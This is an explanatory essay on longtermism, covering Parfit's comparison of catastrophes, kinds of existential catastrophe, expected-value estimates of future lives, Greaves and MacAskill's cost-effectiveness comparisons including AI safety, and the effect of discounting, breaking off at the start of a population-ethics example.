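# Present Civilisation and the Value of the Long-Run Future

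## The question and the concepts it needs

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that making the long-run future go well is one of the main moral priorities of people alive today. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a collection of papers by supporters and critics, describes it in roughly this way. Strong longtermism is the more demanding thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defines the far future as everything later than about 100 years from the decision. If strong longtermism is true, the welfare of people now alive is a small part of what is at stake in those decisions. This would raise the question of how much present civilisation matters, and why. "Present civilisation" here means the people now alive together with their institutions,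 knowledge and cultures.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The usual starting point is a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit took each outcome to be worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater. He supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

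His reason was the length of time ahead. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The death of the last 1% of people would therefore prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

Parfit expected both classical utilitarians and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness to accept the comparison. Utilitarians would accept it because extinction drastically reduces the possible sum of happiness. The others care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. Extinction would prevent the highest achievements in these, which Parfit expected to come in future centuries. People can therefore accept the comparison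 without being utilitarians, but they have to think that something valuable lies ahead.

Parfit guessed right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public about a version in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Of the participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in America thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. A short reminder to think about the long-term consequences raised those shares to 50% and 39%. Other participants read that humanity, unless it went extinct, would live on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way, and that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would recover and reach that future too. Of these, 77% in Britain and 67% in America agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was greater.

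Much of the public's disagreement with Parfit seems to come from not thinking about the long run, or from doubting that it will be any good. However, the last version of the survey stipulates that the survivors recover and build something wonderful, so participants can agree with Parfit in that version without thinking either outcome is likely.

### Two questions in one comparison

Parfit's comparison combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is how much the welfare of people now alive counts against the far future, and the second is whether the far future can be good without present civilisation. Someone who agrees with Parfit has usually answered both at once. She gives the lives of nearly everyone on Earth less weight than the history that could follow them, and she trusts the surviving 1% to rebuild something worth having. That trust makes present civilisation look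 rather dispensable, since it implies that a good far future does not need the other 99% or their cities and universities.

A person's answer to one question does not fix her answer to the other, so there are four positions to hold.

| Weight of present welfare against the far future | Can the future be good without present civilisation? | What this means for present civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Little | No | Protect it, as the only route to a good future |
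| Little | Yes | It is one route among several, and its loss may be only a setback |
| Great | No | Protect it for the sake of people now alive and for the sake of the future |
| Great | Yes | Protect it for the sake of people now alive, even if others could do well without them |

A person could give present welfare little weight and still be strongly committed to protecting present civilisation, though their motive would be unusual. They would guard libraries, power grids and seed stocks, and would mind the deaths of a million people chiefly because those deaths threatened these things.

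In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) imagine, purely for illustration, a utilitarian who values all welfare equally whenever it occurs, and they list priorities she might adopt. She might work to prevent extinction, or any catastrophe that permanently ends advanced civilisation. But she might also just improve near-term welfare, even though her values give the present no special standing. That would be sensible if the long-run path will be the same whatever anyone does now, or if people know too little about their effect on it to guide their choices.

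The two questions do meet in practice. The less the far future counts, the less hangs on whether survivors could rebuild.

### Five events that people run together

"Catastrophe" covers at least five different events in this literature, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

Mass harm to living people is the most familiar of these concepts. A pandemic that kills a billion people while governments, factories and schools keep running is mass harm, but not necessarily anything more.

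Collapse is the loss of industrial civilisation worldwide, with some people surviving. Parfit's 99% war would very likely cause it. The value of the far future would then depend almost entirely on whether civilisation recovers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a case in which war or disease leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns.

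Extinction is the death of all humans with no descendants of any kind. It can happen without anyone being killed, and Schubert and his co-authors also asked about a catastrophe that leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In this version, 47% of British participants judged the step from 80% to 100% greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%, double the share when the catastrophe killed people. In the American sample, the share rose only to 29%, which was not a statistically significant change. Greaves notes that physics guarantees humanity will end at some point, so the thing to worry about is ending early.

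In replacement by a successor, another species, an alien civilisation or an AI takes control of the future from humans, who may no longer exist. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successor has the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. She adds in a note that even a non-sentient AI could bring about a good future if it created large numbers of beings whose lives go well.

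The broad use of "humanity" and "human" hides this possibility. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Baum and his co-authors count as human any civilisation that traces back to the current population. On any of these definitions, humanity could survive in a world that contains no *Homo sapiens*.

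Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or control of resources become fixed for a very long time. It can begin without anyone dying. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the bad version as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

An existential catastrophe can involve any of the five. Bostrom (2003) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is much the same, and Convergence Analysis's *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that he does not mean to exclude animals or successors to our species. Early extinction qualifies under either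 definition. Collapse qualifies if nobody recovers from it, replacement if the successor wastes the opportunity, and lock-in if what gets locked in is poor enough. Mass harm, however terrible, qualifies only if it leads to one of the others.

Existential catastrophes are hard to identify at the time because the loss must be permanent. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it would last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, this person would not yet know whether she had lived through one. Greaves inclines towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which would require her to know only how likely the takeover was to last.

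### Expected value and the two views of welfare

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, use a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The expected value of the gamble is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives, and that of the certain option is one. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, despite a 90% chance of saving nobody.

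Many people do not reason this way about extinction. Coleman and colleagues gave participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, and it did not change how highly they ranked extinction against other social problems. This does not refute the rule, which is about how people should choose. Still, many people do not accept that huge stakes can make a small probability a top priority, even after someone has explained the reasoning, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial treatment of very small probabilities.

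Calculating expected value requires a measure of how good each outcome is, and the total view is the simplest proposal. On this view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, regardless of who has it or when they live. Adding a happy person to the world improves it, just as making an existing person happier does. If future lives would be good on the whole, early extinction is therefore enormously bad, because it removes all of them from the total.

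If we combine the total view with expected value, Parfit's comparison depends on a number he did not give. Let V be the value of a long and good future, p the probability of reaching it from peace, and r the probability of reaching it after a war that kills 99% of people. Assume for now that no successor replaces humanity if everyone dies, and that V is so large that the deaths in the war itself are negligible by comparison. Going from peace to the 99% war then reduces expected value by (p − r) × V, and going from that war to extinction reduces it by a further r × V. The second reduction is larger only if r is more than half of p.

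Suppose, for illustration, that peace gives a 60% chance of the good future. If the survivors of the war would still have a 50% chance, the war reduces expected value by 0.1 V and the last step reduces it by 0.5 V, so the last step is the greater loss, as Parfit thought. If they would have only a 20% chance, the war reduces it by 0.4 V and the last step by 0.2 V, so the majority was right about which step is greater, though not for the majority's reasons. The possibility of successors also makes the last step a smaller loss. If other beings would build an equally good future after our extinction with probability s, the loss is only (r − s) × V. A total utilitarian needs to estimate the chances of recovery and replacement before judging how bad Parfit's 99% war would be.

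Person-affecting views hold that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, so adding happy people is not in itself an improvement. In *Summary*, a short guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley describes the approach as caring about making lives good but not about making good lives. On Bostrom's account of such a view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse, not because future people never get to exist. This reverses Parfit's comparison, at least if we count deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. Parfit knew this and had set such views aside earlier in the book. He argued that our choices change which people come into existence, so a policy can have plainly bad effects in later centuries without being worse for any particular person.

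Another distinction is between instrumental and final value. Instrumental value is the value a thing has only because of what it leads to, such as the value of a train ticket to visit an old friend. The visit itself has final value (some writers say terminal value), because it is worth having for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. For example, a person can cook because she wants dinner and also because she enjoys cooking.

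Present civilisation has instrumental value if a good far future depends on it. It loses that value as soon as another equally good route opens up, even though nothing about the people living now has changed. Final value does not depend on whether there is another route. On the total view, people now alive already have some final value, because their welfare counts in the sum like anyone else's. Greaves and MacAskill say they do not think near-term benefits are small in absolute terms, but they claim that the benefits available in the far future are many times larger. It is a separate question whether a civilisation has final value beyond the welfare of the people in it.

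### From Parfit to strong longtermism

Parfit's two pages took about four decades to become a worked-out position. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian has reason to settle space quickly, since every year of delay wastes resources that could support worthwhile lives, but should care much more about safety, because delay loses a small fraction of the future and an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. Beckstead widened the aim from survival to how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years, so that it includes improving a future that will happen anyway as well as preventing its loss. He considered only good and bad consequences, not other moral considerations. Ord sorted existential catastrophes into those that lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible state. Greaves and MacAskill, who name Bostrom and Beckstead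 as precedents, then separated two theses that earlier discussion had tended to blur. The axiological thesis is that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are, and the deontic thesis is that they matter most to what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill defend both, and claim to need much weaker assumptions than total utilitarianism.

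## The argument that nearly all value lies in the far future

The axiological half of strong longtermism rests on three premises: the future holds a vast number of lives in expectation, a life in a million years counts for as much as a life today, and some things people can do now would change how the far future goes. If all three are true, the far-future effects of those acts are much bigger than their near-future effects, and anyone ranking options by how good they are can start with the effects that come after the next hundred years.

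Thornley lists only the premises about size and influence. The argument also needs the premise about equal weight, because a vast future would matter little if lives lost value with distance in time. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state this premise as the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

Beckstead divides the moral side of the argument more finely, into four assumptions. How good history is depends on how good each period of it is, taken separately. A period with good lives in it is better than an empty one. The date of a period makes no difference to its value. A gamble is worth its expected value. Together these let us write the expected value of the future as a sum over centuries:

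V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that civilisation survives to century t, N(t) is the number of people we should expect in that century if it does, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. Estimates of the size of the future are estimates of P and N. If Q were negative, any increase in P or N would make the future worse. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, since people commonly suppose that present lives are, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably do at least as well. Greaves and MacAskill similarly begin by assuming that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare.

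### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom reached some very large values of N in 2003 by asking how many people the stars could support. He assumed the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star and built with advanced nanotechnology might perform 10⁴² operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run about 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. Bostrom also estimated that the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans if each star supports ten billion.

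These figures are populations at a single time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ digital lives or 10²³ biological ones. Per second, that is roughly 10²⁹ digital lives or more than 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste. He thought it should matter to many people besides utilitarians, including those who value relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided they think these goods add up across people and count no less when they come later.

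On these numbers, technology that brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom still put safety far ahead of speed. To see why, suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years and value builds up evenly over that time. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains at least 1% of what a successful future would be worth, so it would justify that delay. Arriving a year early is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom could say that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of *over* 10 million years.

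Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed does not depend on whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people or 10²³, because delay and catastrophe each remove a fraction of the same total. Someone who finds his population estimates fanciful can still accept the ranking, provided she expects civilisation to have a very long time available. The estimates do matter when comparing safety with ordinary good works, such as preventing malaria.

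### How many lives to expect

For that comparison, Greaves and MacAskill start with how long humanity might last. *Homo sapiens* has already survived for over 200,000 years, and other researchers have inferred from this record an expected future of at least 87,000 years, counting only natural causes of extinction. Mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average. Humans are more widespread than other mammals and have better tools, so longer timescales may also be relevant, such as the 30 to 100 million years between mass extinctions or the billion years or so that the Earth should stay habitable. For population, Greaves and MacAskill use a United Nations projection of a plateau near 11 billion by 2100 and estimates of how many people the Earth can sustain, most of which exceed 5 billion.

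Settling space or creating conscious digital beings would remove these limits. A civilisation spread across the Solar System would have access to over two billion times as much sunlight as now reaches the Earth, and the Milky Way may have more than 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars. Digital beings could travel more easily, and the same energy would support more conscious life. Greaves and MacAskill took the following scenarios from the philosopher Toby Newberry. Each total is the duration multiplied by the number of lives per century.

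| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude that the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario with any real probability. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth, with 10¹⁴ future lives, and gives the remaining 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way, with 10³⁶. Her expected number of future lives is about 0.0001 × 10³⁶, or 10³², which is a billion billion times the number in the scenario she is nearly certain of.

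Pessimistic scenarios affect the expected number of future lives much less than optimistic ones do. A 50% chance of no future lives only halves the expected number. But someone might expect 10 billion lives per century for a million years. If she then allows a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, her expected number rises a hundredfold.

This makes it hard to get a small average without near-certainty that humanity will never leave the Solar System. Greaves and MacAskill ask how surprised we would be to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. At lottery odds of one in ten million, the biological Milky Way scenario alone still contributes 10²⁹ lives. They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates about 10³⁰, and about 10²⁸ even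 under extremely pessimistic assumptions about the larger scenarios. For comparison, Newberry cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived.

These averages are less reliable than they look because they depend on very small probabilities. If we take the last row of the table at face value, an average of 10³⁰ requires giving that row a probability below one in a quadrillion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in a quadrillion from one in a trillion, yet the difference multiplies that row's contribution by a thousand. The high estimates support the claim that the expected number is enormous, but they give little reason to prefer one enormous number to another.

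Greaves and MacAskill share some of the worry about making the argument depend on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, so they use three estimates in their calculations. The shares in the last column are the 8 billion people now alive divided by each total.

| Estimate | What would produce it | Share of lives held by people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Main: 10²⁴ | A one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans | 1 in 125 trillion |
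| Low: 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and no chance of digital life or wider settlement | 1 in 125 million |
| Restricted: 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, and no chance of anything larger | 1 in 12,500 |

If every life has equal value, these are also shares of value. They count each living person as one whole life, which overstates the near future's share because most people have already lived part of their lives. Adding everyone born in the next hundred years would roughly double that share. Even then, the near future would hold less than 0.02% of the total on the restricted estimate, which excludes space travel and digital minds.

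Thornley gives another way to reach the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, using a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion lives per century. But the total could be lower. If we expected humanity to last only the 87,000 years inferred from our species' record, there would be about 9 × 10¹² lives, roughly a tenth as many. People alive now would then account for about one in 1,100 of them.

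### The benefit ratio

Knowing that the near future holds a tiny share of all value is not enough to decide how to spend $100. If nothing done now affected the far future, only the near future would matter to the decision, even if it held just one part in 125 trillion of all value. Greaves and MacAskill therefore compare the benefits people can bring about.

They call their central claim the benefit ratio. It is true of a decision when the greatest far-future benefit achievable without net harm to the near future is many times the greatest achievable near-future benefit. They measure benefits against a world in which the money or time is wasted, and judge each option by what people know when choosing.

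From this they derive a precise form of axiological strong longtermism, which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

To see how the derivation works, suppose the best available near-future benefit is 1 unit, and some harmless option offers 100 units in the far future. The best option overall must then be worth at least 100. Any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90, and since at most 1 of those units can lie in the near future, at least 89 must lie in the far future. If 100 is also the greatest far-future benefit available, an option that delivers 89 is near-best for the far future as well. The last step fails if the available options include ones that do great near-term harm, since one of these might deliver 1,000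 far-future units at a near-term loss of 950. Greaves and MacAskill therefore exclude such options when they derive the claim about what is near-best for the far future. This leaves open whether anyone may harm the present for the future's sake.

The argument concerns important decisions about how a society or an individual spends money that could support any cause, and how someone chooses a career. A donor with $10,000 reduces the risk of catastrophe by a hundred-thousandth as much as a billion-dollar programme does, but she can also buy only a hundred-thousandth as many bednets, so the ratio of risk reduction to bednets is about the same for both. The chance that her own donation prevents a catastrophe is very small.

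### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill's near-future example is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life this way at around $4,000 in 2020, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on near-term benefits, though they admit that a more speculative project, or work for farm animals, might do better. They also leave out the effects of bednets on later centuries. They say it is possible, but unlikely, that handing out bednets is the best way to make the far future go well.

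Greaves and MacAskill estimate the far-future benefit of spending $100 by multiplying the resulting reduction in extinction risk by the expected number of future lives. Asteroids are the clearest case. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked all asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide in over 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact of that size has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. On those assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100 spent.

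Finding the remaining asteroids would be less cost-effective. It would cost at most another $1.2 billion, but the chance of such a collision in the next century is only 1 in 150 million. With the same assumptions about deaths and warning, the money would reduce extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion, according to Thornley.

For pandemics, they begin from published estimates of the chance that disease causes extinction within 100 years, which run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They average the results of two methods that give lower estimates and get 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. The estimate is meant to be cautious, because the cost is at the top of the expected range and the programme would not be aimed specifically at extinction.

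The AI calculation concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed people at nearly everything. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, within a century. They also assumed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

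| Use of $100 | Lives on the main estimate (10²⁴) | On the low estimate (10¹⁸) | On the restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, already done | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety, on the 2021 assumptions | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

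On the main and low estimates, every far-future option beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only option still available that beats them. The Spaceguard Survey has twice the value of bednets on this estimate, but nobody can fund it again. Pandemic prevention falls just short of bednets, but would match them if the risk were 1 in 16,000 instead of 1 in 22,000.

Spending $1 billion on bednets saves 250,000 lives. To do as much good on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a far-future programme with the same budget would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 400 million. On the main estimate of 10²⁴, a reduction of 1 in 4 quintillion (a 4 followed by 18 zeros) would be enough. A critic can reasonably question whether a given programme achieves the first reduction, but to dispute the second she would have to argue that the programme has essentially no effect,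 or that such small probabilities should not guide decisions.

The figures also use one unit for two different things. A bednet prevents the death of a child who already exists, while tracking asteroids mainly increases the number of people who will ever live. The comparison is fair on the total view, but people who hold person-affecting views reject it when extinction is at stake.

Greaves and MacAskill need only one far-future option that works, and they add two that do not depend on any of these programmes. A society could fund research into which programmes would help, or invest its money until a better opportunity appears. Either could be worth more than direct spending now, provided later governments or donors use the findings or the money well.

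### The AI figures since 2021

Without space travel or digital minds, the case depends on AI, for which Greaves and MacAskill had the weakest evidence. They said there was no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% figure was deliberately low. Most expert estimates at the time were between 1% and 10%, and the median in an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%.

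Researchers' estimates have since risen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, the question was worded differently for different researchers that year, and the median for each wording was 5% or 10%. The next survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

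If we replace 0.1% with 10% and change nothing else, spending on AI safety becomes a hundred times more valuable. On the restricted estimate, $100 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with 0.025 lives if spent on bednets.

That would put a lot of trust in a survey. Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 round replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The question also includes disempowerment, which may not be as bad as extinction. Other groups give lower numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts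 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% when they were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. On the restricted estimate, AI safety beats bednets only if the risk from AI is above 1 in 4 million, assuming that $1 billion still prevents 1% of catastrophes. The median estimate of total extinction risk is far above that threshold when people answer with a percentage, but below it when they answer with odds.

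It would be odd to conclude from this that the risk is 1 in 15 million, because people are bad at judging very small probabilities, and AI researchers who have thought about the subject mostly give estimates thousands of times higher than the threshold. Still, the surveys are less precise than the calculation seems to be.

They also provide no evidence about the other assumption, that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill estimated this themselves, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. They expect the next $100 to do less good as the field grows, and are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best far-future programmes. A higher estimate of the danger therefore makes AI safety more valuable only if more money would still pay for useful work.

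### What the conclusion means for the present

Bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100 on all three estimates of the future's size, so their near-term benefit is small only compared with the far-future benefits. A child saved from malaria gains as much whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people come after her. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to a teenager deciding what to study. Her enjoyment over the next few years matters, but it is not the most important consideration.

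The argument also covers fewer decisions than its conclusion might suggest. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case concerns a small set of risks, a small set of choices, and the value of doing slightly more about those risks than people do now. Many supporters and critics have in mind a broader version, in which far-future effects determine the value of nearly every choice and would continue to do so for decades, even after large investments. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible. The calculations about asteroids, pandemics and AI support only the narrower one. They give a donor who could support any cause a reason to prefer AI safety to bednets, but they do not show that a doctor should base her treatment decisions on effects in the far future.

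## How the conclusion changes with discounting and population ethics

In the last section's calculations, a life in the year 500,000 counted as much as a life today, and every extra happy life counted as a gain. Rejecting either assumption changes how much of all value lies more than 100 years away. Even a small yearly discount can cut the share from 99.99% to about a third. On some views about adding people, the far future still dominates the total but makes it worse.

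### Three reasons to count a later benefit for less

Economists usually apply a yearly discount rate to later costs and benefits. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace the reasoning behind the standard formula to a 1928 paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption (the goods and services people use), g is the rate of economic growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The term δ is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later.

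The growth part, ηg, applies only to goods. If incomes grow by 2% a year and η is 1.5, we should discount goods by 3% a year, so $100 in a century counts for about as much as $5 now, because people will be richer then and $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The fact that money does less for the rich gives no reason to think that a rich person's pain or early death matters less, so growth does not affect the premise about equal lives.

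Extinction risk is another reason to discount, since a later benefit is wasted if nobody is there to receive it. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone. The formula for the value of the future already includes this risk in the survival probability P(t), so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. Parfit wanted to keep the risk among the probabilities, while Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to put it in the rate. Either way, the rate should include only risks that the decision cannot change, because otherwise the danger of extinction would become a reason to care less about preventing it.

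That leaves pure time preference as the only one of the three that reduces the weight of welfare itself.

### What a 1% rate does

At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a benefit keeps about 37% of its weight after 100 years and about 0.005% after 1,000. If the same amount of welfare occurs every year, the share of total value after year 100 is also about 37%, because each year's welfare from then on has 0.37 times the weight of the welfare 100 years earlier. The table assumes constant welfare for a million years.

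| Yearly rate | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Share of value beyond year 100 | Whole future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 37% | 100 |
| 2% | 14% | 0.0000003% | 14% | 50 |

On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a 1% discount rate leaves the equivalent of 10 billion lives, of which 3.7 billion lie beyond year 100. Spending $100 on AI safety was worth 100 lives on the 2021 assumptions. With discounting, it is worth about 0.004 far-future lives, compared with 0.025 lives for bednets. If the risk from AI is 10% instead of 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.4 and AI safety again does more good than bednets. However, the same $100 would do even more good within the next hundred years, so the far future would no longer be the main reason to spend it.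 Greaves and MacAskill accept this kind of result. They call a zero rate "near-essential" and say their argument fails with even a modest positive rate.

They may concede slightly too much, because the far future need not be a constant stream. Suppose civilisation fills the Solar System 1,000 years from now and reaches the 10¹⁹ lives per century in Newberry's scenario. At a 1% rate, a 1 in 70,000 chance of this would carry as much weight as the next hundred years. If it took 2,000 years, the chance would have to be about 30%. Settling the galaxy would not help, since crossing it takes at least 100,000 years, and by then the discount would have reduced the value of any population to practically nothing. So someone who accepts a 1% rate can still be a strong longtermist, but only if she expects very fast growth soon.

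### Whether a positive rate is justified

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and put it down to weak imagination. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble 2023) quotes an example from Greaves that makes the same point. If a child will suffer terribly in 300 years, and we could do as much about it as about the suffering of a child today, it would be strange to think the future child's suffering less important. At a discount rate of 1% a year, about 20 such children would matter as much as one today. Greaves and MacAskill say that nearly all moral philosophers favour a zero rate of pure time preference. Economists are more divided, with 38% favouring a zero rate in a survey of specialists in discounting.

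Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive discount rate without claiming that later welfare is worth less in itself. They compare it to a parent's concern for her own child, which does not imply that other children are less valuable. One of their arguments, based on equality, is that later generations will probably be better off, so it may be unfair to ask people today to carry burdens that richer people could carry more easily. Parfit objected that some future people will be badly off, and that we should not discount their welfare just because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help. But even if that is right, the argument depends on how wealthy people are, not on when they live. If civilisation collapsed and later people were poorer, the same argument would support giving them more weight.

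Their other main argument is about special relationships. People alive today have a closer tie to the next generation, who are their children, than to anyone born a thousand years from now. This could justify some partiality, but a constant yearly rate is a strange way to express it. At 1%, someone born in the year 5000 counts about 20,000 times as much as someone born in the year 6000, though both are equally strangers to us. A more natural weighting would fall for a few generations and then level off. If everyone after the first century counted for a tenth as much as people now, the far future would still hold 99.9% of the total value over a million years.

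Extinction risk might also change how patient people are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who face a yearly chance m of dying and a yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person treats the two dangers alike, multiplying the weight of each later year by (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can disregard m if births replace deaths, but not M, because extinction would kill her descendants too. Her yearly factor is therefore 1 − M. If she revises her estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%, the weight she gives to year 100 falls from 90% to 37% of the weight she gives to the present.

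Growiec and Prettner infer that the greater the danger people perceive, the less reason they have to invest in preventing it, unless they believe the investment would lower the risk. That exception covers every programme in the longtermist case, so this paradox mostly concerns other long-term projects, such as planting forests. But a higher risk can still make prevention less valuable. Permanently halving a yearly risk of 0.1% extends humanity's expected future by 1,000 years, while halving a risk of 1% extends it by only 100.

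### Two futures

Even without discounting, the conclusion can depend on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Two futures can illustrate this, with welfare measured on a scale where 0 is a life on the border of being worth living.

- **The short future:** ten billion people live over the next century, each with a welfare of 60. Humanity then dies out painlessly.
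- **The long future:** the same century is followed by 9,999 more. Each has ten billion people with a welfare of 50.

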